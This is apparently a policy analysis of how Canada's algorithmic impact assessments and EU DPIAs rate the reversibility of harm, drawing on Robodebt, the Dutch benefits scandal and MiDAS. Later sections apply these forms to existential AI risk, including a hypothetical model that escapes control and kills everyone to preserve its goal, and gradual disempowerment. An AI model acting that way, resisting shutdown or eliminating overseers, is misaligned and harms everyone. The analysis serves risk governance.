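These assessments are a convenience sample from three departments. They show how some staff reason, but not how often departments in general choose each answer.

For a larger group of assessments, only the levels are easy to compare. *CIMM* (2023), a parliamentary briefing page from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), lists seven of the department's assessments, all at Level II. One system sorts applications from visitors who want to extend their stay, and another helps process applications to sponsor refugees. A month's delay may endanger a refugee but only inconvenience a tourist. Staff may have answered the reversibility question differently for the two systems, because different answers can add up to similar totals.

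Some tools have no assessment. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, the rules that assign study permit applications to officers don't need one, because they neither make nor recommend decisions. The system for electronic travel authorisations can give final approval by itself, but it predates the requirement for an assessment.

### Small losses on old claims

For the later Employment Insurance model, staff at Employment and Social Development Canada pasted the same two sentences about the backlog into six answer boxes, including those for explaining why they preferred automation and how it would affect people's rights. Readers of the published form can't tell whether the staff considered reversibility and left out their reasons, or never considered it.

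Their other answers give some reason to doubt this. They reported that claimants could challenge a decision, but that the system couldn't produce reasons for it. Since Level I doesn't require notice to clients, some may never learn that there is anything to challenge.

The accuracy figure is also less reassuring than it looks. For the earlier model, Employment and Social Development Canada said that a recalculation had around a 10% chance of changing someone's benefit, and that the model was 90% accurate in identifying "no change" claims. If this means that 90% of the files marked "no change" were marked correctly, marking every file "no change" would be about as accurate. If it means that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, the figure doesn't show how many underpaid claims the program closes by mistake.

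Underpaid claimants lose an estimated median of $300 but an average of $900, so the half with the larger losses must lose at least $1,500 on average. "Reversible" and "brief" may be right for a typical loss but wrong for some of the larger ones.

Staff also treated underpayment as the worst case, although the model flags claims where a recalculation would lower the benefit as well as those where it would raise it. When an officer confirms that the benefit should have been lower, the claimant may owe money. Staff gave the age of the claim as a reason for expecting little impact, but age can make such a debt harder to dispute. The claimant may have thrown away the payslips and spent the money years ago.

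### Tools that can't refuse anyone

The department released the work permit assessment in September 2023, according to the Open Government Portal. Its staff based their answers partly on recourse, including the 90 days that refused applicants have to reapply and the department's record of approving many people it has refused before. They also argued that the tools cause no negative impacts because they can't refuse anyone or recommend refusal.

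The availability of recourse is a weak reason to call a denial reversible. The Federal Court must first agree to hear the case, and an applicant who wins normally gets a fresh decision from another officer rather than a permit. Someone whose legal status has expired generally can't work while waiting for the department to restore it, so even a successful applicant may lose months of wages.

A better argument is that the tools can't refuse anyone. IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* explains that officers can still approve applications that the tools don't, and that an officer makes every final decision. (A PGWP is a work permit for recent graduates.) If the tools only speed up easy approvals, a refused applicant might well have been refused without them.

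That depends on whether a tool's sorting of applications influences the officers who decide them. An officer can see that a tool has placed an application in a more complex group, and might look harder for a reason to refuse it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada trains officers not to let the sorting sway them, and checks whether officers would have approved the same applicants as the tools. This check can catch approvals that the tools shouldn't have given, but it can't detect whether officers now refuse more of the other applicants.

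The same staff answered that the stakes of these decisions were "very high", which added 4 points. They then chose "Little to no impact" for rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment. Both can be true if the first answer describes the permit decision and the others describe the tools. But then the answer on reversibility, which relies partly on what happens after a refusal, would be about the permit decision, while the answers that follow it would be about the tools.

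Tools that only assist a human raise this problem repeatedly. In February 2026, Veterans Affairs Canada published an assessment of a tool that summarises the medical and service records behind disability claims. According to the Government of Canada's record, the tool doesn't decide anything and employees always make the final decision. But a veteran could lose a claim if the summary left out the only medical report linking the injury to their service and a busy employee didn't open the original file.

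### Pay errors more than a year old

The pay assistant helps agents at Public Services and Procurement Canada with cases that are more than 365 days old. Staff described the clients as particularly vulnerable but rated the impacts as "most likely to be brief", reasoning that agents can amend an incorrect transaction. This is reasonable if the impact starts when an agent makes a new mistake and ends when another agent corrects it. But for an employee who has already waited a year for the right salary, another wrong payment prolongs the wait.

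Staff gave health and well-being a "Moderate impact", the highest impact rating they gave, because they expected that less repetitive work would make the agents more satisfied with their jobs. They didn't discuss the health of the employees waiting to be paid.

The backlog comes from Phoenix, a payroll system that has underpaid, overpaid or failed to pay large numbers of federal employees since 2016. In 2020 the government agreed to pay members of the largest federal union up to $2,500 each in general damages, on top of correcting their pay. This suggests that correcting the payments was not enough to undo the harm.

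Few other sources show how departments think about such losses. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 systems in the federal AI Register, which the government launched in November 2025. The entries include each system's users, capabilities, data sources and developer. The researchers argue that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" and leaves out the discretion and uncertainty involved in using it. That makes the text box in the impact assessment more important, because staff have to explain there what a mistake would do to someone.

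### Reversing a decision and reversing its harm

An authority can withdraw a decision and correct the record without restoring what the person lost. Under Canada's pandemic rules in the summer of 2022, travellers entering the country had to quarantine for 14 days unless they were fully vaccinated, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023). ArriveCAN, the border app, wrongly told some exempt travellers to quarantine. The government could withdraw the notice, but a traveller who had obeyed it couldn't get the two weeks back. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the only impact assessment he knew of for the app came a year and a half after its launch (openparliament.ca).

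For recourse to reverse a harm, someone has to notice the mistake, contest it in time, win, and receive the remedy before losing anything permanent. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims. Of these claimants, 700 realise that the refusal is wrong, 350 appeal, 300 win, and 200 of the winners get their money before they lose a home or take on debts they can't repay. The success rate on appeal is 86%, which might persuade an official that mistakes are reversible. Yet only 200 of the 1,000 have fully recovered. (Some of the others may have had savings and lost only the benefit itself.)

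The figures are invented, but the gap between them is a real problem for assessors, because departments see the people who appeal but have to look for those who don't.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the person didn't explain the difference, the agency could treat the average as the person's actual income and demand money back.

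The method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. She earned $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The calculation counted $1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had earned nothing, so she appeared to have claimed too much. To disprove the debt, she might have needed payslips from an employer that had closed years earlier.

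The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging people's incomes didn't fit the legislation. From 2017, an appeals tribunal reached the same conclusion in several individual cases. Those decisions helped the people who had brought the cases. The agency didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the agency went on averaging other people's incomes.

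The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts. It was confident that these were not the only such deaths, although the agency couldn't supply a number.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, or made them repay far more childcare benefit than their mistakes justified. Under an all-or-nothing reading of the law, a parent who had received €12,000 but couldn't prove she had paid her own €400 contribution might have to return the full €12,000. If officials decided she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also denied her an affordable payment plan.

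From 2013, a self-learning model helped select which applications officials would check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score, and that officials had to look for problems in high-scoring files without being told why the scores were high.

Parents could go to court, but for years this gave them little protection. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, and later acknowledged that it had done so for too long. A parent who appealed in 2015 could use every form of recourse and still owe the full amount. An assessor who had answered "Reversible" because parents could appeal would have been wrong about the outcome.

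### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claimants' records with information from employers and flagged differences as possible fraud. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people stopped checking once they found work. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without human review.

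The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment. Someone accused of receiving $2,000 too much could owe $10,000 in repayment and penalties before interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants normally had 30 days to appeal, but this did little to help people who first learned of the accusation when money was taken from their pay.

The agency later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings. About 85% of the 40,000 that the computer had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 that staff had helped make. Human involvement helped, but these figures suggest it was far from a reliable safeguard.

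### What the authorities repaid

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or cases | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | Roughly 40,000 parents recognised as victims | About 44,000 fraud findings overturned |
| Time until large-scale repayment | Up to five years | More than ten years for some parents | Up to four years |
| Repayment and compensation | A$751 million in refunds, then settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | At least €30,000 per recognised parent, plus debt relief | About $21 million in refunds, then a $20 million settlement |
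| Losses that money couldn't restore | Lives, and years of fear and distress | Time with children, relationships, careers | Homes, and years of bankruptcy or damaged credit |

The Australian figures for people and refunds come from the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving the first settlement. That settlement works out at less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid. The government agreed to the larger settlement only in September 2025, almost six years after it stopped relying on averaging alone. In Michigan, the state's Supreme Court did not confirm that claimants could seek damages until 2022, and a judge approved the settlement in 2024.

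Dutch authorities placed more than 2,000 children of parents affected by the benefits scandal outside their homes from 2015 onwards. Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had raised the rate of child protection measures. The number is therefore not a reliable count of children taken because of the scandal, though it is often presented as one. The debts may still have been decisive for some families, since an average can hide such cases. Whether or not the scandal caused a separation, a payment of €30,000 can't restore the early years a parent missed with their child.

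### The case for "Reversible"

It would be unfair to judge every benefits tool by three of the worst cases. Officials correct many mistakes after a phone call, long before anyone loses a home. Most people who received a Robodebt refund presumably recovered, and the agency paid many refunds without waiting for an application. If departments answered "Irreversible" whenever a tragedy was conceivable, they would give that answer for nearly every benefit system.

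Compensation also matters when some losses are permanent, and a finding that a harm is irreversible should never be used to justify paying less. A Dutch parent who can pay off her debts and rent a larger flat has regained something important, even if her marriage is over.

Defenders of automated systems can also point out that the software was only part of the cause. Averaging incomes would have been just as unlawful if done by hand. Dutch courts and legislators allowed the clawbacks, and a parliamentary committee blamed them alongside ministers and tax officials in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). In Michigan, managers chose to treat a failure to respond as evidence of fraud. A questionnaire about software might have missed all of these causes.

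But automation did let the authorities make more mistakes before anyone stopped them. Australia's agency had been investigating about 20,000 such income discrepancies a year, and at Robodebt's peak it sent about 20,000 letters a week. Its ability to hear objections didn't grow nearly as fast. If an office makes 1,000 mistakes a week and can review only 300, the queue grows by 700 a week, even if each mistake would be easy to reverse on its own. After a year, 36,400 cases are waiting, and the last person in the queue will wait well over two years.

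The assessment should also cover the law and management of a programme, since Canadian staff have to rate the impacts of the decision and not just of the code. An assessor can't predict that a court will misread the law for a decade, but can find out whether the office keeps collecting a debt while someone disputes it, which would have made a large difference in all three cases.

### Are the answers well calibrated?

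A "reversible" rating would be well calibrated if nearly everyone harmed by systems with that rating recovered fully. To check this, a department would have to follow up a sample of its wrong decisions, including ones that nobody appealed. None of the four Canadian justifications gives a recovery rate from such a follow-up.

We can still test the reasoning on Robodebt. An Australian official filling in the Canadian questionnaire in 2016 could truthfully have written that Robodebt concerned old claims, that staff could amend a wrong debt, and that anyone who disagreed could ask for a review or go to a tribunal. These statements match the reasons Canadian staff gave for "Reversible" or "Likely reversible", so a reader can't use those reasons to tell a harmless backlog tool from Robodebt.

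The main problem is that staff have no rule for whose harm to rate. They could choose "Difficult to reverse" or "Irreversible", but the questionnaire allows only one answer. "Likely reversible" may have been accurate for the typical person with a Robodebt demand, but it was badly wrong for those who fared worst. The mild answers seem defensible for a small sum on a closed file, provided that the claimant hears about the decision. They understate the harm when people need the income for rent and food, because that harm can become permanent within weeks and a correction can take years.

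## What happens to a civilizational outcome in these scores?

Officials who assess a benefits system can study people harmed by similar systems, but there are no past cases of human extinction to study. Canada's AIA and the DPIA rules probably weren't written with extinction in mind, but both allow for permanent harm, so we can apply them to such an outcome step by step. Two examples make a fair test: an AI model that could escape human control and kill everyone, and a government that slowly hands its decisions to systems nobody can replace.

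### Extinction, collapse and lock-in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorts risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and intensity, how badly each member of the group would suffer. His examples fill a grid:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | A genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

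Bostrom's third dimension is probability, for which he uses the best current subjective estimate. Other things equal, he considers a risk more serious if it is fairly probable and people can change that probability.

The global "terminal" category covers more than death. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) includes both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", so humanity could survive an existential catastrophe.

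*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes the loss of this potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". The result could be a world without humans, a world in which civilization has collapsed and can't recover, or a dystopia in which civilization continues with little or no value. A dystopia could become permanent if a regime taught every child one ideology and controlled every channel through which another might spread, or if automated police could defeat any uprising or coup. Past dictatorships lacked this security because dictators die and soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

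Philosophers disagree about how much hope can remain after an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost expected value. Suppose a regime leaves humanity a 1% chance of ever regaining control. A good future is still possible, so on a strict reading humanity has kept its potential, but it has lost nearly all of the expected value. An official who had to choose between "Difficult to reverse" and "Irreversible" would face the same difficulty.

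The loss can also happen long before anyone feels it. The essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's remark that present actions on climate might "all but lock in such a disaster for the future". In that case, he writes, the existential catastrophe could be happening now. An official estimating how long an impact will last would need to consider harm that may not be apparent for decades.

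### A model that nobody can shut down

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that can plan long projects, write software and break into computer networks, and its developers can't rule out that it will pursue a goal they didn't intend. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises why some researchers think such a system could kill everyone. A very capable system could have almost any goal, and most goals are easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to switch the system off. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips eliminates the people who might stop it. Kasirzadeh calls this a "decisive" existential risk, an abrupt, large-scale event. Its likelihood is disputed, but an assessment should at least be able to record it.

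Canada's directive wouldn't apply to the company, because it binds only federal departments. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number at about 97 institutions. The directive wouldn't apply to a department that trained the model for research either, because the guide excludes experiments to avoid burdening researchers. That makes sense for a permit tool, since a test on sample data can't refuse anyone a permit, but a model that can break into networks might do damage from the test environment. The directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces and national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

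The directive would apply if a department used the model to summarise claimants' files for benefits officers. Another department that used the same model only for brainstorming and drafting documents wouldn't need an assessment. The danger to humanity is the same in both cases because it comes from what the model can do.

The DPIA does better at this step. It applies to companies and comes before the processing starts, so a developer training on large amounts of personal data from the web would probably have to complete one first. However, a developer that built an equally dangerous model from computer code and chemistry papers, with no personal data, wouldn't need a DPIA for the training.

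Suppose both assessments go ahead. The Canadian staff have to rate the impacts of a decision on a benefit claim. Refusing a claim doesn't cause human extinction, so a careful official could leave extinction out and still answer the question correctly.

Some of the Canadian wording points the other way. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives the directive the objective of reducing risks to "clients, federal institutions and Canadian society". The interests at stake in the questionnaire include the health and well-being of communities and the sustainability of ecosystems, as well as the rights of individuals. The death of everyone would harm every community, so an official who wanted to record the danger could find words for it. But an official who hadn't thought of it would find little in these phrases to suggest it. (The question about ecosystems might even count in the model's favour,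 since many of them would do well without people.)

The French regulator's scale for the DPIA lists death in its top grade, so the assessor can enter the harm there. But the assessor also has to connect the harm to the processing of personal data, and that connection is weak because the names and addresses in the training data aren't what makes the model dangerous.

### What the assessors don't know

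The developers don't know whether the model would escape control. Under Canada's rule for unknown answers, a department in that position selects "Reversible" and "brief", which together apparently add 2 points, the same as for a late payment to someone with savings.

A better rule for unknown answers would help only officials who realise they don't know. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people often fail to anticipate catastrophic harms from AI, so analysts can't list them and give each one a probability. An official who has never thought of such a harm will consider only the benefit claim and choose "Reversible" with some confidence, rather than "unknown".

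### One ruined life and eight billion

Even if an official considers extinction, the gravest answers available are "irreversible" and "perpetual", which apparently add 8 points. That is also the right score for a patient who goes blind in one eye. A fatal car crash, a genocide and the end of humanity would all get the same 8 points, although they are in three different cells of Bostrom's grid.

The other impact questions can't distinguish the two systems either, because their highest answer is a very high impact. The hypothetical system that refuses subsistence benefits already had the most serious answer to every impact question, and it scored 73 of 126 points. If the department ran that system on a model that could also end humanity, staff would have no worse impact to select, and the total would still be 73, which is Level III. Because of this ceiling effect, the impact score stays the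 same even though the second system could kill nearly eight billion more people.

The French scale has the same limit. Its top grade describes harm to one person and includes both death and substantial debts. European guidance lets assessors raise a rating when a harm affects very many people, but not above 4, the top grade.

### When the chance is small

In a DPIA that multiplies severity by likelihood, many assessors would give extinction the lowest likelihood grade, which reduces its score from a possible 16 to 4. If an assessor believed the chance of extinction was 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be 800,000 deaths, based on eight billion people alive.

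Replacing the grades with real numbers creates the opposite problem. A 1 in a billion chance of extinction works out at eight deaths on average, so one wild guess could outweigh everything an office knows about its claimants. Greaves observes that such catastrophes are so large that even a tiny reduction in their probability could plausibly have a very high expected value. This may be a good reason for a government to spend money on preventing them, but it is a poor basis for comparing two benefits systems when the people who supply the probabilities cannot check them.

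Canada's level descriptions take likelihood into account, although its questionnaire doesn't multiply anything by likelihood. In the 2023 directive, a Level IV decision "will likely have very high impacts", and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat kept "will likely have" in its 2024 proposal. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity doesn't fit that description. It doesn't fit the Level I description any better, but an official who went by the most likely outcome would assign it to Level I.

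### The safeguards at the top level

A ceiling effect does little harm if the safeguards for the top category are strong enough for the worst case in it. The scheme's most useful safeguard against a dangerous model is probably the Level IV requirement that at least two experts review the system. They can come from the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and a reviewer from there might well notice that the model can break into networks.

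The others were designed for a different problem. A human has to make the final decision on each claim, but an officer who approves payments has no control over what the model does with its access to the department's computers. The Treasury Board can refuse to let the department use the system, but the company would still have the model and could run it elsewhere. Under the DPIA rules, a developer that finds a high residual risk has to consult the data protection regulator, whose staff know a great deal about personal data but may never have tested a model for dangerous abilities. Rules written for the most advanced models start from those abilities.

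### Kolt on rules made for individual victims

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that proposals for regulating AI tend to miss large-scale harm because they concentrate on immediate risks to individuals. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt identifies three gaps in the American and European proposals: general-purpose models, the spread of AI tools to people who misuse them, and the slow erosion of social and political institutions.

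Kolt cites Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never became law and recognised only physical, psychological, property and financial harm to individuals. Under that definition, a system that made elections meaningless without causing any individual one of these harms would have done no harm. Canada's AIA is broader because it includes communities.

Kolt was writing about drafts of the EU's AI Act, and the final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, so that part of the criticism has lost some force. Many of the black swans Kolt discusses are also less than existential. Most societies recovered from the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, which would put both in the "endurable" column of Bostrom's grid. But the criticism of rules built around individuals applies to recoverable disasters too, and an instrument that has trouble recording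 a financial crisis will have more trouble recording anything worse.

Kolt recommends giving more weight to the worst case when nobody can quantify a risk. He draws on Sunstein's account of the maximin principle, under which regulators choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Sunstein thinks the principle is usually a bad guide to policy but useful where nobody can assign probabilities. Someone still has to decide which worst cases to count. Refusing to use a model can also have terrible results, for example if the model would have helped to contain a pandemic. Kolt accepts that neither regulating nor holding back is safe by default.

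### Four hundred systems, each of them reversible

In the second example, which involves no escape or attack, a government automates 40 kinds of decision a year for ten years, starting with parking permits and going on to benefits, school places and parole. Each system takes over the work of 50 officers. For five years after they leave, those officers could come back and do their old jobs. After that, they have retired or forgotten too much.

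Canada's directive fits this case much better, because most of these systems make or support decisions about clients. But its scope guide excludes systems that apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age. It also excludes systems from before April 2020, unless a department has significantly modified them, and some whole institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency. Even a full set of assessments would therefore not cover everything the government had automated.

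For each system, staff consider what a wrong decision would do to a client. They might fairly answer "Reversible" for a parking permit and "Difficult to reverse" for parole. They wouldn't have to say whether the department could still do the work without the system, because that isn't an impact of a decision on a client. In a DPIA, the harm to each person from one more automated process would probably be in the lowest two grades. Even if that harm were almost certain, its low severity would limit the product of severity and likelihood. The GDPR lets a controller assess a set of similar operations together, which could bring several benefits systems into one document, but not school places and parole as well.

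After five years, the government has 200 systems, and all 10,000 officers they replaced could still return. After ten years, it has 400 systems. Doing their work by hand would take 20,000 officers, but only the 10,000 who left in the last five years could return. The government lost the ability to go back to doing all the work by hand in the sixth year, when the 201st system replaced its officers. The assessment for that system would have looked much like the one for the first. The 50 officers it replaced were still available, so a department could truthfully have said it could switch the system off.

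So a change can be irreversible as a whole even when every part of it is reversible. All 400 systems could plausibly need reversing at once if they use the same underlying model, because a fault in that model affects all of them on the same day. Kolt makes this point about general-purpose models and compares it to a 2017 case in which a flaw in one widely used piece of software exposed the financial records of 143 million consumers.

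Each assessment also starts from a new baseline. The 400th system is compared with a government that already runs 399 others, so the change it adds looks tiny. David Collingridge, whom Kolt quotes, described the result as a dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

However, the arithmetic alone does not establish a permanent loss for humanity. A government that had lost half its officers could train new ones, at great cost and over several years, so the change would be difficult to reverse. It would be permanent only if something else prevented recovery.

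### Two accounts of how recovery could fail

Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In her illustration, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses have worn down trust and institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. More resilient societies might have survived the same attack.

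She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach every country, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, because those economies recovered. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, and answers that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the monitoring would work, and she leaves setting critical thresholds to later research.

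*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a civilizational outcome that doesn't require a collapse. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because they can't function without people. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has to keep some of their goodwill. If AI systems do that work and generate most of the tax revenue, the state needs its citizens much less. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the results would have little to fear from strikes or from soldiers who refused to shoot.

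Kulveit and colleagues add that people couldn't easily use one institution to repair another. A state could tax AI companies and pay an income to everyone who has lost a job. This would solve the economic problem, but people who used to fund the state would now depend on it, so they would have less power over it. Competition also discourages holding back, since a country or company that insists on human decisions may fall behind those that don't. All this can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals", so every one of the 400 systems could pass its assessment.

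For much of this time, the change might look like good government. Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime could fall and public services could improve while citizens lose influence. A department that monitored complaints would probably see fewer of them.

Their evidence comes partly from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison supports the mechanism but does not show that it is inevitable. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, very likely because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Political habits and laws can outlast the dependence that helped create them, at least for a while. No historical case can show how long they would last if nearly all human work became unnecessary.

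*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection matters more for the permanent part of the loss, which seems to require AI that can replace people almost everywhere, than for the first ten years of the example. Those years need no further progress, because a government can lose its experienced officers to quite mediocre software. But if AI stalled at processing claims, the state would still need people to write its laws, run its economy and serve in its army, and those people would keep the power to change course.

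There may be no single system to assess. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. Much of the response would have to happen downstream, by shaping how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are still met. Kulveit and colleagues propose economy-wide metrics, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

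### Safeguards against a slow transfer

Canada's safeguards suit the second example better than the first. At Levels III and IV a human makes the final decision, so some people keep practising making these decisions. The 2024 proposal would also have departments record every time a human overrides a system. If officers overrode 4% of its results in the first year and 0.1% in the tenth, someone could find out whether the system had improved or the officers had stopped checking. The continuity plans that the 2024 proposal dropped came closest to addressing the problem, because departments had to think about how to work without the system.

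The weakness is that most of the 400 systems would be at Level I or II, where they can decide without direct human involvement. Human involvement is also expensive. Kolt considers it a poor way to supervise systems that work quickly and on a large scale, and would rather invest in automated auditing. Automated auditing could work well against a dangerous fault in a single model, but it could worsen gradual disempowerment, because the government would then depend on AI to check its AI as well.

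### Could the criteria be a seed for something larger?

One can still argue that governments should build on the Canadian criteria when they assess catastrophic risk. The argument has four premises:

1. Permanence is what makes an existential catastrophe different from other disasters.
2. Canada's criteria already measure permanence, for communities as well as individuals.
3. Departments already have to apply them and publish the results, so extending them would be easier than starting again.
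4. Questions that work for small permanent harms will also work for large ones.

Bostrom and Ord both require an existential catastrophe to be permanent, and humanity could recover from even a terrible war if it did no permanent damage. But a fatal car crash is permanent too, so a form must also measure scope to distinguish it from an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's grid includes scope, which the two Canadian criteria omit.

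The wording of the criteria covers communities, but in practice the published answers are about claimants, applicants and employees, and the question is about a decision. A government could change the question with a few words, but it would be harder to change how staff read it after they have spent years filling in the form for permits.

Using the existing assessment has an advantage, because there is already a duty to complete and publish it, while a new instrument could take years to agree on. But staff would also bring their existing habits to it. They have called harms reversible because an appeal exists, and they might call the adoption of 400 systems reversible because each can be switched off.

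The weakest premise is that the same questions work for harms of any size. An official can learn whether eviction is reversible by talking to people who have been evicted, but for a permanent loss of human control, the official would have only arguments and scenarios, and would need different expertise to judge them. Officials could still ask, before using a system, whether people could recover from the harm and how long it would last, but the points, levels and safeguards would need major changes.

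### Is an administrative form the wrong place?

A sceptical official might answer that human extinction is too speculative for an administrative form. If staff had to estimate the chance of extinction for every permit tool, most would write zero and a few would write something alarming, and neither answer would be much use. Kasirzadeh herself notes that the data behind quantitative estimates of existential risk are scarce and unreliable. The exercise would also take staff time away from current claimants' needs, such as working out how many days a tenant can go without a housing allowance.

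The official could add that the form was made for a different purpose. According to the scope guide, Canada's directive is meant to keep departments transparent, accountable and fair in automated decision-making. On this view, the form isn't defective if it misses civilizational harm, and a government that worries about dangerous models should regulate the companies that build them, not the benefits office.

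It seems right for a benefits office to leave the danger of a model escaping control out of its assessment, because the office can't test for that danger or contain it. Answering "Reversible" on the form does no harm unless someone takes it as a judgment about the model. Someone might, because the published result is a single "impact" level with no note of what the staff left out.

The reply is much less convincing for the slow transfer of public decisions. The directive exists to govern systems like those 400, and each department would know facts relevant to the danger, such as how many of its officers could still do the work themselves. That number isn't speculative, but the questions on reversibility and duration don't cover it.

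## How do rules written for catastrophic AI risk use irreversibility?

The main rules for the most advanced AI models focus on catastrophic harm but, unlike Canada's questionnaire, give no points for irreversibility. The EU's code of practice treats it as one of several risk characteristics, and OpenAI uses it to help choose which risks to track. California and New York leave it out of their definitions of catastrophe.

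### One characteristic of a systemic risk

Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow the EU's 2025 Code of Practice to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would affect only about 5 to 15 companies.

Developers list the risks that their model could create and decide which of them are "systemic". A systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Developers also consider six contributing characteristics:

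| Contributing characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows as models become more capable, or may appear only in the most capable ones |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach |
| High velocity | The harm can arrive faster than safeguards can respond |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The harm leaves lasting changes that people can repair only with great difficulty, or not at all |
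| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm |

Under the definition, a risk is difficult to reverse if, once it has materialised, it "creates persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or if the changes are "permanently irreversible". This is more precise than "Difficult to reverse" on the Canadian form, because a developer has to consider effort, resources and time. But the same label covers both a power grid that takes ten years to rebuild and the extinction of humanity. The word "persistent" also seems to exclude a loss that is irreversible but brief.

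This characteristic is contributing, not essential, so a risk can be systemic without it, and a permanent harm that lacks an essential characteristic isn't systemic. For example, the loss to the government that automates 400 kinds of decision doesn't depend on the most advanced models, so a developer wouldn't have to identify the risk. If advanced models did cause a slow transfer of power, the code would offer more places to record it than Canada's questionnaire does, because the code's examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from concentrated power.

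Developers must always identify four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These four are on every developer's list whether or not the harm is reversible. Reversibility has no separate role in the later steps either, when developers estimate the probability and severity of each harm and then judge whether the risk is acceptable, usually with tiers based on what the model can do. Developers may count permanence as part of severity but don't have to, so a developer could describe a loss of control as irreversible and then treat it like a harm that people could repair in a year.

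### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

Irreversibility has more influence in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for preparing for severe harm from its models. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI sets capability thresholds for "Tracked Categories" of risk, which must meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify how advanced AI would lead to the harm.
2. Measurable: tests can follow the relevant capabilities closely.
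3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: people couldn't bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without advanced AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

The "or" in the last criterion means that a harm can qualify without being permanent. Four invented cases show how it works, assuming that each harm is large enough to be severe:

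| Case | Felt immediately? | No feasible remedy? | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack stops all card payments in a country, and banks restore them after a month | Yes | No | Yes |
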